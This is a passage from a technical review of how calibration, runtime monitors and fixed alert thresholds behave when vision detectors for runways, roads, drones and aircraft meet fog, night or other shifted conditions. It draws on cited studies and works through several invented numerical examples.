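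Keeping the highest of several scores probably contributes to this. Suppose a network outputs four boxes around each possible runway, with scores of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, and 70% of the possible runways are real. The average score of 0.70 matches that rate. Filtering then keeps only the boxes with a score of 0.85, but still only 70% of them are correct. To find out whether the scores behind an alert are calibrated, engineers therefore need to check the boxes that remain after filtering.

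### Driving detectors in fog, rain and darkness

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving images from a dataset called BDD100K. They then tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which finds and classifies objects in a single pass. The other two were Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer. The last column of the table shows how far mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy across all thresholds, fell at night relative to clear weather:

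| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, fog | ECE, rain | ECE, snow | ECE, night | Loss of accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 | 63% |

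The YOLO detectors lost more than half their accuracy at night, yet their ECE stayed at about 0.02 or lower. Missed objects explain part of this. When YOLOv8m put a box around a car, it was right 85% of the time in clear weather and 76% at night. But the share of cars it found fell from 76% to 55%, and the share of buses fell from 55% to 12% (the night images contained only 57 buses).

Boxes with very low scores may also have kept the ECE down. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes with an average score of 0.80, of which 60 are correct, and 900 boxes with scores near 0.01, of which 1% are correct. The first group's average score exceeds its accuracy by 0.20, but the ECE over all 1,000 boxes is only 0.02. Any useful threshold would discard the 900 low-scoring boxes and leave the overconfident ones. An ECE calculated only on boxes above the threshold in use would be more informative.

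Faster R-CNN and DETR were worse calibrated in all four conditions than in clear weather. Their high ECE is probably not due to architecture alone. DETR's mean average precision on clear images was 0.28, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for the YOLO detectors, so the shared training schedule may not have suited it. Using pretrained detectors, Huseljic and colleagues found DETR better calibrated than Faster R-CNN with its usual filter.

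The effect of fog is hard to isolate because the clear and foggy images come from different datasets. Two of the YOLO detectors were slightly more accurate in fog than in clear weather, which suggests that the foggy scenes were easier in other ways. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Huseljic and colleagues tested detectors under a more general change, using photographs from a different collection. On traffic scenes, accuracy fell and calibration got worse, with the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy rising from 0.036 to 0.067 for DETR and from 0.057 to 0.135 for Faster R-CNN with its filter. On elephants and giraffes, the gap stayed at 0.019 for DETR, and both detectors became slightly more accurate. The animals were about 50% bigger in the new photographs. A different source of images does not necessarily make calibration worse, and the difficulty of the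 new images seems to matter a lot.

Better calibration would not necessarily help a detector find more objects in fog. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) summarise a test by Kuzucu and colleagues on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with artificial fog. The dataset is commonly used to test detector calibration under shift, and *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) also uses it. In the test by Kuzucu and colleagues, isotonic regression lowered calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0 on a measure that accounts for box position, but the detector still located objects less well in fog.

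Taylor and colleagues measured missed objects and false boxes rather than calibration. They left a YOLOv8x detector unchanged and looked for score thresholds that would keep the average share of missed objects within 20%. With a single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. It missed 28% to 36% of objects at night with a threshold chosen on clear-day images from BDD100K.

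Lower thresholds could bring the night figure back to 20%, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. The many false boxes suggest that real objects and background had also become harder to tell apart, which rescaling a single score cannot fix. If darkness had only lowered all scores by the same amount, a lower threshold would have restored the original performance.

### A runway detector on degraded images

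Dario and colleagues ran their YOLOv5-n runway detector on 2,212 synthetic LARD images of 79 runways that were not in the training or validation set. Each image contained one runway. They discarded all boxes with a score below 0.695, then counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or output a false box. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the unaltered images. Of the boxes it output, 86.9% were correct, and it found 78.1% of the runways.

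(These figures do not quite fit together. If the detector missed 21.9% of the runways and each image had one runway, at least 21.9% of the images should have been wrong.)

A box in roughly the right place but with an overlap of only 0.6 counts as two mistakes, a false box and a missed runway. The error rate therefore includes poorly placed boxes as well as runways the detector missed completely.

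Dario and colleagues added three runtime monitors, checks that run beside the detector and can reject an image or its output:

- The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted approach cone. It uses data of the kind that satellite navigation and inertial sensors provide. It does not check the weather, because LARD's synthetic images come with no weather information.
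- The input monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in each image. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images, for example in the outermost 1%.
- The feature monitor examines numbers from the last layer before the detector's output. It stores the ranges these numbers take for correct detections in training, and rejects detections outside them.

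The results on unaltered images, as shares of all 2,212, were:

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Wrong images accepted | Correct images rejected | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

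Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images the detector got wrong, but they also rejected images it had handled correctly, which made up 31% of all images. The last column compares the monitors with random rejection, where about 20% of the rejected images would be wrong. The ODD and input monitors were barely better than this on ordinary images, and only the feature monitor was clearly better.

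The input monitor rejected 19.1% of the unaltered images. If its cut-offs exclude the lowest and highest 1% of training values for each of four properties, it would reject at most 8% of images that closely match the training set. If Dario and colleagues used those cut-offs, the new runways already looked noticeably different from those in training.

The artificial corruptions changed the pixels but not the position data, so Dario and colleagues did not run the ODD monitor on the corrupted images. The table shows all five corruptions at the highest strength, plus two milder cases. Each pair gives the wrong images and the correct images that a monitor rejected, as shares of all images:

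| Corruption | Detector wrong | Input monitor: wrong / correct rejected | Feature monitor: wrong / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 4.1% / 15.0% | 4.0% / 6.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Extreme brightness | 60.5% | 60.5% / 39.5% | 20.4% / 9.8% |
| Heavy defocus blur | 61.6% | 61.6% / 38.4% | 13.0% / 15.4% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
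| Heavy frosted blur | 40.7% | 28.4% / 43.3% | 8.3% / 10.4% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% / 67.9% | 3.9% / 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

In heavy noise, the input monitor rejected every image, which removed all the errors but left the aircraft without a runway detector. In light noise, it rejected 99.8% of images even though the detector was right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection rates acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice, but they conclude that monitors like these do not yet keep the system available often enough for safety-critical use.

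The input monitor also largely missed medium frosted blur, which imitates frosted glass. The blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected only 19.4% of the blurred images, almost the same share as without corruption. The blur apparently left all four properties within their usual ranges.

The feature monitor did badly in heavy noise. The detector made errors on 81.6% of the images, but the monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images. Only 36% of the images it rejected had errors, compared with the 82% expected from random rejection. Missed runways may explain this. The monitor examines the features of boxes that the detector outputs, so it has nothing to examine when an image has no box. If heavy noise caused mostly missed runways, the images that still had boxes would have been the easier ones.

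Dario and colleagues did not compare the detector's scores with its accuracy, so these results do not show whether the scores stayed calibrated. Suppose noise lowers every box's score from 0.9 to 0.5, and half of the boxes are correct. The detector is perfectly calibrated in noise, but the threshold of 0.695 discards every box, so it misses every runway. Alternatively, the scores could stay at 0.9 while the boxes move to the wrong places. Both cases would produce a high error rate, but only the second would be a calibration failure, and it would be more dangerous if other software trusted the boxes.

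### Predicting runway corners and their errors

A network that outputs runway corners predicts how far off each corner is likely to be, rather than the probability that the corner is correct. If it places a corner at column 412 with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, and errors follow a bell curve, the true corner should lie between columns 408 and 416 about 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside such ranges. Engineers can compare coverage with the stated level at, for instance, 50%, 80% and 95%, much as they compare confidence with accuracy.

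In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues from Stanford University and A³ by Airbus built such a system. It works in four steps:

1. The system cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels around the runway out of the full image. In the experiments, the square always contained the whole runway, so errors in finding the runway were not part of the test.
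2. A network produces a map for each of the four corners, with higher values where the corner is more likely to be. A softmax over the map turns these values into weights, and the weighted average of the positions is the predicted corner.
3. A separate output layer predicts a standard deviation for each corner's horizontal and vertical position.
4. The software searches for the aircraft position and attitude from which the real runway corners, whose coordinates it knows, would best match the predicted ones. Corners with smaller standard deviations count more.

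The weighted average can fall between the cells of a coarse map. If three cells at columns 10, 20 and 30 have values of 0, 2 and 1, their weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the predicted column is 21.5.

The network learns the standard deviations by minimising the negative log-likelihood. For a coordinate with true value $y$, predicted value $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is, apart from a constant,

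$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma.$$

For an error of 3 pixels, the loss is 4.5 if the predicted standard deviation is 1 pixel, 1.6 if it is 3 pixels and 2.3 if it is 10 pixels. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's standard deviations match its typical errors. But the network learns this match only from the training images, and nothing in the formula makes the predicted standard deviation grow with the error on an unfamiliar image.

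(The paper prints the loss with a logarithm term twice as large as it should be. Taken literally, this would teach the network standard deviations about 30% too small. It may be just a misprint.)

Valentin and colleagues trained on 10,093 LARD images and checked the results on 1,261 others. The average error was between 0.50 and 0.80 pixels across three standard base networks, and the system processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. They checked coverage for the smallest network and found it close to the stated levels, although the network was slightly overconfident. For safety-critical use, they suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20%.

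If errors are normally distributed and 20% larger than predicted, a range meant to contain 95% of true corners contains about 90%, and one meant to contain 68% contains about 60%.

These figures describe calibration in familiar conditions. Valentin and colleagues split the images at random, so the training and validation sets probably contained different pictures of the same runways. Dario and colleagues split by runway to avoid this. A 20% increase fitted on such validation images may therefore be too small for new runways, and the test did not measure calibration in fog or with a new camera. Valentin and colleagues call for further studies on real images.

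### Checking whether the corners fit together

Valentin and colleagues warn that the network may be very confident and badly wrong on out-of-distribution images, so its standard deviations cannot be the only safeguard. They added a test adapted from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty signals by checking whether the measurements are consistent with each other.

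The four corners have eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude have six unknowns. This leaves two spare pieces of information. The software fits the best position and attitude, calculates where the corners should then appear, and takes the difference $r_j$ from each predicted coordinate. With the predicted standard deviations $\sigma_j$, the test statistic is essentially

$$t = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2.$$

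If the errors are independent and match the predicted standard deviations, $t$ follows a known distribution (chi-squared with two degrees of freedom) and exceeds 9.21 in only 1% of cases. The system rejects the image if $t$ is above the chosen limit. (The algorithm as printed rejects an image when the chi-squared density is above a threshold. This would reject the images that fit best, so the researchers presumably meant the cumulative probability.)

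The experiment was based on a real error in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Imitating this error on all the validation images produced test statistics clearly separate from those of the unaltered predictions. The result is encouraging for large errors at one end of the runway, but the experiment did not include smaller errors or degraded images.

Errors that all the corners share are much harder to find. If a replacement camera bracket shifts the image 20 pixels to the right, all four corners move together, and the picture looks almost the same as if the aircraft were pointing slightly further left. The software finds a position and attitude that fit well, so $t$ stays small. Valentin and colleagues say that the test gets weaker as the errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors are undetectable. This limitation is serious under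 distribution shift because a new lens or mounting affects the whole image.

The test also depends on calibration. If the standard deviations are too small, $t$ becomes too large and the system raises too many false alarms. If they are too large, $t$ becomes too small and more faulty images pass. Valentin and colleagues explain both effects correctly, but then say that slight underconfidence is preferable because it keeps the test sensitive to failures at the cost of more false alarms. Those are the effects of overconfidence, where the standard deviations are too small.

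This contradicts the paper's own analysis. Underconfidence means standard deviations that are too large, which makes the test less sensitive and reduces false alarms. For example, a faulty set of corners with $t = 20$ exceeds the limit of 9.21, but if every standard deviation doubles, $t$ falls to 5 and the test misses the fault. The advantages and disadvantages the paper describes are those of slight overconfidence.

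Underconfidence can still be safer when navigation software combines the camera with other sensors, because larger standard deviations give the camera less influence. Engineers could use one set of standard deviations for the test and larger ones for combining sensors.

### Real landings and real fog

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, by Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, most of them at Airbus, uses more than a million real images from landings at several airports. The images start about 6,000 metres from the runway and include day, dusk, dawn and night. The researchers kept a trained corner-finding network, YOLO-NAS-Pose, unchanged and added output layers that predict the uncertainty of each corner. The predicted corners therefore stay the same, which could save engineers from revalidating them.

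For each corner, the new layers predict an ellipse instead of separate horizontal and vertical ranges. The ellipse can be long in one direction, for instance along a runway edge that is hard to locate. The researchers then fitted a temperature for each type of corner on 5% of the images, held out from training and testing. A temperature of 1.2 makes every ellipse for that type of corner 20% longer and wider.

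On ordinary test images, coverage was close to the stated levels for both small, distant runways and large, close ones. To achieve this balance, Klushyn and colleagues gave small runways more weight when training the new layers. In their tests on photographs of people, uncertainty for small objects was clearly less well calibrated without such weighting.

Results on those photographs also showed that the bell curve itself can be the wrong shape for the errors. The original network's training loss hardly changes once an error is very large, so training does little to correct the worst mistakes, and large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts. For the smaller version of the network, the average difference between stated and actual coverage was 0.058 with a bell curve and 0.002 with a distribution that allows more extreme errors. The runway system still uses the bell curve because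 the navigation software requires it. The bell curve worked better for runways than for the objects in the photographs, probably because runways vary less in shape and are less often hidden.

Klushyn and colleagues measured coverage only for objects that the network had found, so their measure, like ECE for boxes, excludes complete misses. The uncertainty of the aircraft's position was less well calibrated than that of the corners, partly because the calculation uses a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate far from the runway. The calculation also treats the camera's properties and mounting as exactly known, which is another reason, so it would not account for a lens that differs slightly from its specification.

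They also tested the system in fog at Charlotte Douglas International Airport, a distribution shift from the training images. The network failed in several frames, and the predicted ellipses did not consistently grow when it did. The researchers give example frames but no coverage figure for fog. These frames show that good calibration on a million ordinary images does not guarantee a warning in fog, but they cannot show how often the warning would be missing.

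As a hypothetical example of how such a failure could affect navigation, suppose the camera's position estimate has a stated standard deviation of 2 metres and the satellite estimate has one of 4 metres. Software that weights each source by the inverse of its variance gives the camera 80% of the weight. If fog causes a camera error of 30 metres but the stated standard deviation stays at 2, the combined position is wrong by 24 metres, assuming the satellite estimate is accurate. Klushyn and colleagues recommend additional safeguards for this reason, such as monitoring the input images or checking the integrity of the navigation solution.

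The real fog at Charlotte may also be a harder test than Dario and colleagues' artificial fog, which at its strongest raised their detector's error rate only from 20% to 29%. The two systems and their training images differ too much for a direct comparison, but a small effect from artificial fog does not show that a detector performs well in real fog.

### Calibration figures and error figures

The six main studies in this section differ in what they measured after conditions changed:

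| Study | Changed conditions | Calibration in ordinary conditions | Measured in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahin and colleagues | Real fog, rain, snow and night on roads | yes | calibration and errors |
| Huseljic and colleagues | Photographs from another collection | yes | calibration and errors |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real bad weather and night on roads | no | missed objects and false boxes |
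| Dario and colleagues | Artificially degraded runway images | no | errors and their detection by monitors |
| Valentin and colleagues | Artificially misplaced runway corners | yes | detection of the misplaced corners |
| Klushyn and colleagues | Real fog at one airport | yes | example frames only |

Some of the missing runway figures would be easy to obtain. Dario and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could record the score and correctness of every box on the 15 corrupted versions of the test set. They could calculate the ECE for boxes scoring above the 0.695 threshold and report it alongside the missed runways. The equivalent figures for Klushyn and colleagues' system would be the coverage of its ellipses in fog and the share of frames in which the network finds no runway. Their landing images are proprietary, so Airbus would probably have to publish those figures.

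## What changed conditions do to a fixed alert threshold

An alert threshold fixed during development does not change when fog, darkness or a new camera shifts the network's scores. The system may then raise far more false alerts or miss far more hazards, even if the network still ranks hazardous images above harmless ones as reliably as before. How much these errors increase depends partly on how the engineers chose the threshold.

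### Three ways to choose a threshold

The most direct way starts from costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a frame shows a hazard, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alert and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed hazard. Alerting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, so alerting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

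If missing a vehicle on the runway is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the system should alert whenever the probability that a vehicle is there exceeds 1%. Taylor and colleagues apply the same rule to driving. If a user would accept $\lambda$ false alarms to avoid one missed object, their cut-off is $1/(1+\lambda)$.

This threshold follows from the costs alone, but it works only if the score is the probability of a hazard, at least near the cut-off. Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model to turn a detector's outputs into probabilities. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was only about 0.001 on driving images from the same collection as its training data. But on foggy images from another dataset, 17% of the boxes with probabilities near a cut-off of 9.1% were real objects. These probabilities were too low, so the rule would discard some boxes that were worth keeping.

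Engineers can instead choose a target false-alarm rate. They run the network on hazard-free development images and set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores, for example the 99.9th for one false alert in 1,000 frames. The scores don't have to be probabilities, but their distribution on hazard-free images must be the same in service as in development.

Systems that reject uncertain inputs commonly set their threshold at the 95th percentile of uncertainty on validation data, which rejects 5% of ordinary inputs by design (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023, *Unified uncertainty calibration*). *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) sets a robot's warning threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from a run in normal conditions. The paper also cautions that counting warnings on that same run does not give a false-alarm rate for new data.

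The threshold can also be a number of frames. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) describes a system that reports another aircraft only after detecting it in several frames in a row. In the researchers' recordings, 31 frames was the shortest run that produced no false alarms. Requiring fewer frames would have let the system report aircraft when they were farther away, but with some false alarms.

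A third option is the threshold with the best F1 score on development data:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct alerts}}{\text{all alerts} + \text{all hazards}}.$$

One more alert with probability $p$ of being correct adds $2p$ on average to the numerator of $F_1$ and 1 to the denominator, so it raises $F_1$ only if $p$ is more than half the current $F_1$. With calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes $F_1$ is half the maximum $F_1$, so it cannot exceed 0.5. Dario and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.695 this way, which suggests that their detector was overconfident around that score, unless very few boxes scored near it.

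Choosing the threshold by F1 also sets how heavily a missed hazard counts relative to a false alarm, without anyone having decided it. For Taylor and colleagues' detector, the best F1 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 1.8, so a missed object counts as only 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems far too low for a vehicle on a runway.

### Hazard alerts

*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) studies a real hazard detector that looks for objects on the runway from a Boeing aircraft about to land. The detector gives each object a confidence between 0 and 1. The following example is invented and instead uses one unbounded score per frame.

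Suppose frames with a vehicle on the runway have normally distributed scores with a mean of 2, and frames without one have a mean of −2. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and the system alerts above a score of 1. If one frame in 1,000 contains a vehicle, the odds that a frame with score $s$ contains one are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{999}\,e^{4s}.$$

At the threshold, the odds are 0.055 and the probability is 5.2%. By the cost rule, this is the right threshold if a missed vehicle is about 18 times as bad as a false alert. The table shows what happens if the threshold stays at 1 while the scores change. The last column counts a false alert as 1 and a miss as 18.3:

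| Change in scores | Vehicles missed | False alerts on empty runways | Probability of a vehicle at the threshold | Cost per 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 0.13% | 5.2% | 4.3 |
| All rise by 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 23 |
| All fall by 1 | 50% | 0.003% | 75% | 9.2 |
| Only vehicle frames fall by 1 | 50% | 0.13% | 8.3% | 10.5 |

If all scores rise by 1, the system produces about 17 times as many false alerts. It now alerts when the probability of a vehicle is only 0.1%, the same as for a frame picked at random. It also misses fewer vehicles, so a test that counted only misses would show an improvement. If all scores fall by 1, the system misses half the vehicles and does not alert until the probability reaches 75%.

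In both cases, the scores rank frames exactly as well as they did in development. A randomly chosen frame with a vehicle scores higher than a randomly chosen frame without one 99.8% of the time, and moving the threshold by 1 in the direction the scores moved would restore the original error rates.

Moving the threshold helps much less in the last row of the table, where fog makes vehicles harder to see but doesn't affect the scores of empty runways. The threshold with the lowest cost is 0.83, which would reduce the cost only from 10.5 to 10.2. The system misses half the vehicles because the images contain less information.

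An approach has many frames, so even a small false-alert rate per frame can lead to a high rate per approach. With 100 frames and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alert on an approach to an empty runway is 13% in development conditions and 90% after all scores rise by 1. If all 100 frames always gave the same result, the chances would be 0.13% and 2.3%. The real values should lie in between, because the frames share a runway and weather, which makes their errors partly correlated.

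A threshold can also become unsuitable when vehicles appear more or less often, even if the scores do not change. If engineers choose the threshold with the best F1 on a dataset in which half the frames contain a vehicle, they would set it at about 0. If only one frame in 1,000 contains a vehicle, the threshold with the best F1 is 1.58. A threshold of 0 would produce false alerts on 2.3% of empty frames, and only about 4% of all alerts would be real. A threshold chosen for its false-alarm rate does not have this problem, because that rate depends only on frames without a vehicle.

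### Low-confidence alerts

A low-confidence alert works only if confidence drops when the network makes mistakes. Suppose the system alerts whenever its confidence in the runway's position is below 0.7. The network is calibrated on clear frames. Of 1,000 clear frames, 900 have a confidence of 0.95 and 100 have a confidence of 0.60. Of 1,000 foggy frames, 850 have a confidence of 0.90, but the position is right in only 60% of them, and 150 have a confidence of 0.60, but the position is right in only 40% of them.

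| Frames | Wrong outputs | Alerts | Wrong outputs with an alert | Wrong outputs without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 85 | 100 | 40 | 45 |
| Fog, overconfident | 430 | 150 | 90 | 340 |
| Fog, calibrated | 430 | 1,000 | 430 | 0 |

In fog, the network makes about five times as many errors as in clear weather but raises only 1.5 times as many alerts. The share of wrong outputs that trigger an alert falls from 47% to 21%. The system would therefore seem only slightly less confident to the crew, even though the number of errors without an alert rises from 45 to 340.

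A correction that matched confidence to accuracy in fog would lower a confidence of 0.90 to 0.60 and one of 0.60 to 0.40. All 1,000 frames would then raise an alert, including the 570 with a correct output. An ensemble whose members disagree in fog could have the same effect. Alerting on every frame may be right if a system that is wrong 43% of the time should not be in use at all. But if the operational design domain (ODD) includes such fog, the system would be unavailable in conditions it was designed for.

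The change from almost no alerts to constant alerts can be sudden, because frames from the same approach tend to have similar scores. If confidence during an approach has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.03, about 5% of frames fall below the 0.7 threshold. If the mean drops to 0.65, about 95% do. Replacing a single network with an ensemble can cause a drop like this even in clear weather, so the old threshold may no longer work after that change.

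Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz make a related criticism of systems that reject an input whenever a separate uncertainty score is too high. The decision does not depend on how clearly the network recognises the input, so the system may reject images that are easy to classify. If the uncertainty score is poor, the system may also accept objects that belong to none of the network's classes.

### The consistency test on runway corners

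The consistency test that Valentin and colleagues apply to the four runway corners also uses a fixed threshold. If the true errors match the predicted ones, the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom gives the chance that the test statistic $t$ exceeds a threshold $x$:

$$P(t > x) = e^{-x/2}.$$

Now suppose that haze makes all the true errors $k$ times as large as predicted. The statistic grows by a factor of $k^2$, and a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ becomes

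$$e^{-x/(2k^2)} = \alpha^{1/k^2}.$$

The table gives the rate per frame for two thresholds:

| True errors relative to predicted | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 times | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1.2 times | 4.1% | 0.034% |
| 1.5 times | 12.9% | 0.60% |
| 2.0 times | 32% | 5.6% |

When errors are 1.5 times as large as predicted, the alarm rate rises 13-fold at the first threshold but 600-fold at the second. A threshold set for very rare alarms lies far in the tail of the distribution, where a slightly wider spread causes a large relative increase in alarms. Safety-critical systems are likely to need such thresholds, so they need more accurate error predictions.

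Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing the predicted errors by 20%, which would bring the false-alarm rate back to 1% if the true errors were 1.2 times as large as originally predicted. If errors in haze were 1.5 times as large as originally predicted, they would still be 1.25 times as large as the increased predictions, and the false-alarm rate would be about 5%.

Requiring several alarms in a row, as the 2019 aircraft-detection system does with detections, lowers the false-alarm rate but makes it more sensitive to changed conditions. If errors are independent and each frame has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that three given frames in a row all raise one is one in a million. At 12.9% per frame, that chance rises to about one in 460. Such runs are more common when errors persist from frame to frame.

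### Measurements in changed conditions

Few studies measure false alerts and misses at a fixed threshold. Taylor and colleagues note that most research on detectors in bad weather reports average precision, which doesn't show how a system would perform at one particular threshold.

When Dario and colleagues tested aviation monitors, one barely responded to degraded images and another raised alerts almost constantly. Heavy noise quadrupled the detector's error rate but raised the feature monitor's rejection rate only from 10.6% to 13.2%. In heavy fog, the input monitor rejected 95% of images.

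In *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) studied detectors that look for other aircraft. They simulated images from the regions around four US airports, with six types of cloud. They then trained one YOLOv8 detector on all the conditions and another only on images near Palo Alto with little or no cloud, taken between 08:00 and 15:00.

The detector with limited training found around 93% of the aircraft, even in conditions it had not seen. But 1.6% of its boxes were false near Palo Alto, and 18% were false near Boston. Each image shows one other aircraft, so false boxes rose from about 1.5 to about 21 per 100 images. The detector trained on all conditions produced only about 0.3 false boxes per 100 images overall.

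The detector sometimes did worse in conditions that look easy to people. With the limited training, 18% of its boxes were false in clear weather, compared with 5% under scattered cloud. Smyers and colleagues suggest that aircraft may blend into the terrain when the air is clear, or that clouds provide a paler background with more contrast.

The detectors were also tested in simulated encounters between two aircraft, where the system could climb or descend to avoid a collision. Both detectors were best at finding Boeing 737s, yet the rate of near mid-air collisions with 737s was between the rates for the two smaller aircraft. Error rates per frame therefore do not fully predict the outcome of a whole encounter.

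Misses can also rise steeply, as Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, found with a detector that watches the sky for drones. They trained it on clear images and then tested it with artificial fog:

| Conditions | Drones missed | Boxes that were false | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8% | 3% | 0.956 |
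| Fog level 1 | 26% | 13% | 0.819 |
| Fog level 2 | 42% | 20% | 0.679 |
| Fog level 3 | 62% | 27% | 0.503 |
| Fog level 10 | 99% | 92% | 0.048 |

The researchers conclude that fog lowers the detector's confidence until real drones fall below the threshold. The remaining boxes were still well placed, with an average overlap of about 0.75 at every fog level. But the drop in average precision shows that fog also damaged the ranking of the scores, because average precision depends on their order and would not have changed if fog had lowered them all equally. No new threshold could therefore have restored the original performance.

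Training on a mixture of clear and foggy images reduced the share of missed drones from 62% to 18% at fog level 3 but raised it from 8% to 10% in clear air.

The figures for other aircraft and for drones may not come from a fixed threshold. Evaluation software for YOLO detectors usually reports misses and false boxes at whichever threshold gives the best F1 on each test set. In the drone results, the share of false boxes jumped from 27% to 66% between fog levels 3 and 4 while the share of missed drones barely changed, which is consistent with the software switching to a lower threshold. If the threshold was reset for each test set, one fixed in clear weather would have had the same F1 or a lower one at every fog level.

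*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tests a failure detector on TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position while it taxis. The detector flags a failure when the variance between an ensemble's predictions exceeds a threshold. The researchers found that its performance depended critically on the threshold, and that some scenes that caused a failure by day were safe at night because the runway lights helped TaxiNet estimate the position.

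In driving, Taylor and colleagues tested a single bad-weather threshold, and the detector missed too many objects in fog. It exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data, so the failure did not depend on one choice of images.

Choosing a separate threshold for each kind of weather brought no real benefit, changing the total cost of misses and false alarms by between −2% and +3%. The hazard example may explain this result. When fog hides objects without affecting the background's scores, misses rise sharply, but the lowest-cost threshold barely changes. No threshold could recover 11% to 18% of the objects, because the detector never put a box around them.

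*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) gives stronger evidence that a fixed threshold can work outside the place where it was chosen. The paper's driving system estimates where its labels are wrong by applying a threshold to distances between image features. The researchers chose the threshold on images from London, then used it in the New Forest and Scotland. They measured F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. In both places, the F0.5 score at the London threshold was within 0.2% of the best score any threshold could achieve.

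But an F-score can stay almost the same while the error rates change a lot. In the hazard example with one vehicle in 1,000 frames, thresholds of 1.5 and 1.65 have F1 scores of 0.719 and 0.720. The higher threshold produces 44% fewer false alerts but raises the share of missed vehicles from 31% to 36%. The London threshold may therefore be a good compromise everywhere even if neither error rate stays constant.

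### Does calibration matter if the ranking is good?

Within a single condition, calibration matters little for setting an alert threshold. If a network ranks hazardous images above harmless ones, engineers can put a threshold between them and choose it for its false-alarm rate, even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. Temperature scaling does not change the alerts from a single hazard score if the threshold is rescaled to match.

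The argument fails when conditions change but the threshold stays fixed. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, point out that AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. A network can therefore rank images equally well on two datasets even though the best threshold for one is a poor choice for the other. They stress that in real use someone has to choose the threshold in advance.

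In the hazard example, the ranking measure is 99.8% both before and after all scores rise by 1. If half the frames come from each condition and all are ranked together, it falls only to 99.5%. The rise in scores produces 17 times as many false alerts, but someone who checked only the ranking would hardly notice the change.

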